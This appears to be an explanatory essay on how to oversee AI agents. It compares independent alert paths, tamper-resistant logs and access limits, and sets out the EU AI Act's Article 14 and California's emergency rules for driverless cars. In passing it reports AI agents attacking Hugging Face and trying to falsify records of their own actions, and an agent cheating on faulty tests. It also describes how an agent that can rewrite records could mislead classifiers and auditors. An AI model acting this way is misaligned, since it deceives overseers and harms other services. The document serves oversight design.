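People with no connection to an agent can notice harm that it fails to report. At Buncefield, drivers and passers-by gave the warning that finally reached staff. Hugging Face likewise cut off OpenAI's agents before OpenAI noticed the attack. The agents had no control over what Hugging Face observed or whom it told.

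Outsiders tend to report problems late, because they usually see effects rather than causes. At the Buncefield fuel depot, petrol had been escaping for up to 24 minutes when staff pressed the fire alarm. Outsiders can also be mistaken, and an attacker could flood a public reporting line with false complaints. An operator therefore needs staff who can check reports and have the authority to stop the agent, or the reports will just sit in a queue.

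Gomez found that giving the agent a channel for reporting defects, together with a written policy, sharply reduced cheating on faulty tests. But the agent decides whether to use the channel, so it cannot serve as an independent alert path.

California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published on Public.Law, lets a police officer issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The manufacturer has no say in whether the officer issues a notice, but the DMV receives the notice through the manufacturer.

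### If the agent can shape the evidence

Each of these designs needs some evidence that the agent has not tampered with. The three alarms on Buncefield's gauge were useless once the gauge stuck, however well engineers had chosen their limits. Similarly, if a classifier, an auditor and an alert counter all use records that an agent can rewrite, one false record can mislead all three. This case is the bottom row of the common-cause table, where a third channel adds nothing. The concern is realistic because the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify records of their own actions.

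Some protections do not depend on the agent's own reports. Systems that the agent cannot write to can record its actions as they happen, so later changes to its account will conflict with the record. Supervisors can also compare its work with information from elsewhere, such as a bank statement or a customer's complaint. Planted tests stay informative as long as the agent cannot tell them from ordinary tasks. Limits on access work even when supervisors detect nothing, because an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however misleading its reports are.

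These protections cover actions better than judgements. A log can prove that an agent opened 40 documents, but not that its summary of them is fair. A bank or a customer might not notice a distorted summary either. To check such work, a supervisor may have to repeat a random part of the task without seeing the agent's answer. This takes a lot of effort and still leaves most of the work unchecked.

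### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

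A stop button helps only if somebody knows when to press it and the button works. The control screen at the Buncefield fuel depot displayed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require an alert path independent of the AI system, a maximum alert rate or a response deadline. A provider could use an independent path to help people detect anomalies, but might argue that other measures are enough.

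These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the original start date for them was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that only fixes bugs in an online shop. The Council of the EU's text of the amendment mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply.

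Those standards matter because the law does not define "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to specify when oversight is effective or when a supervisor understands a system's limitations well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. This fits the experiments on approval prompts, in which people's decisions depended on what the prompt showed and probably also on how many prompts they had already answered.

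California's rules for driverless cars are narrower and easier to check. Since 1 July 2026, the state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, has required manufacturers to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. A remote human operator who knows the situation of all the company's cars on public roads must answer within 30 seconds. During the December 2025 blackout, one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. The operator must be able to immobilise a car, have it move as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. Most cars must also carry a two-way voice link that reaches an operator within 30 seconds.

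Emergency officials can also order cars to stay away from an area, and the manufacturer must send that order to its fleet within two minutes. Officials can do this even if no car has detected a problem and requested help. The order is therefore a stronger safeguard against under-alerting than the telephone line, although the manufacturer still has to pass it on.

The 30-second rule protects emergency callers from the effects of over-alerting only if a company has enough staff to answer them while its cars are also requesting help. If the same people handled both, the company would be most likely to break the rule in a large blackout, when emergency services would most need a quick answer. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces powers to restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation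 when public safety requires it. Under the Vehicle Code, the department also cannot renew a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency communication requirements.
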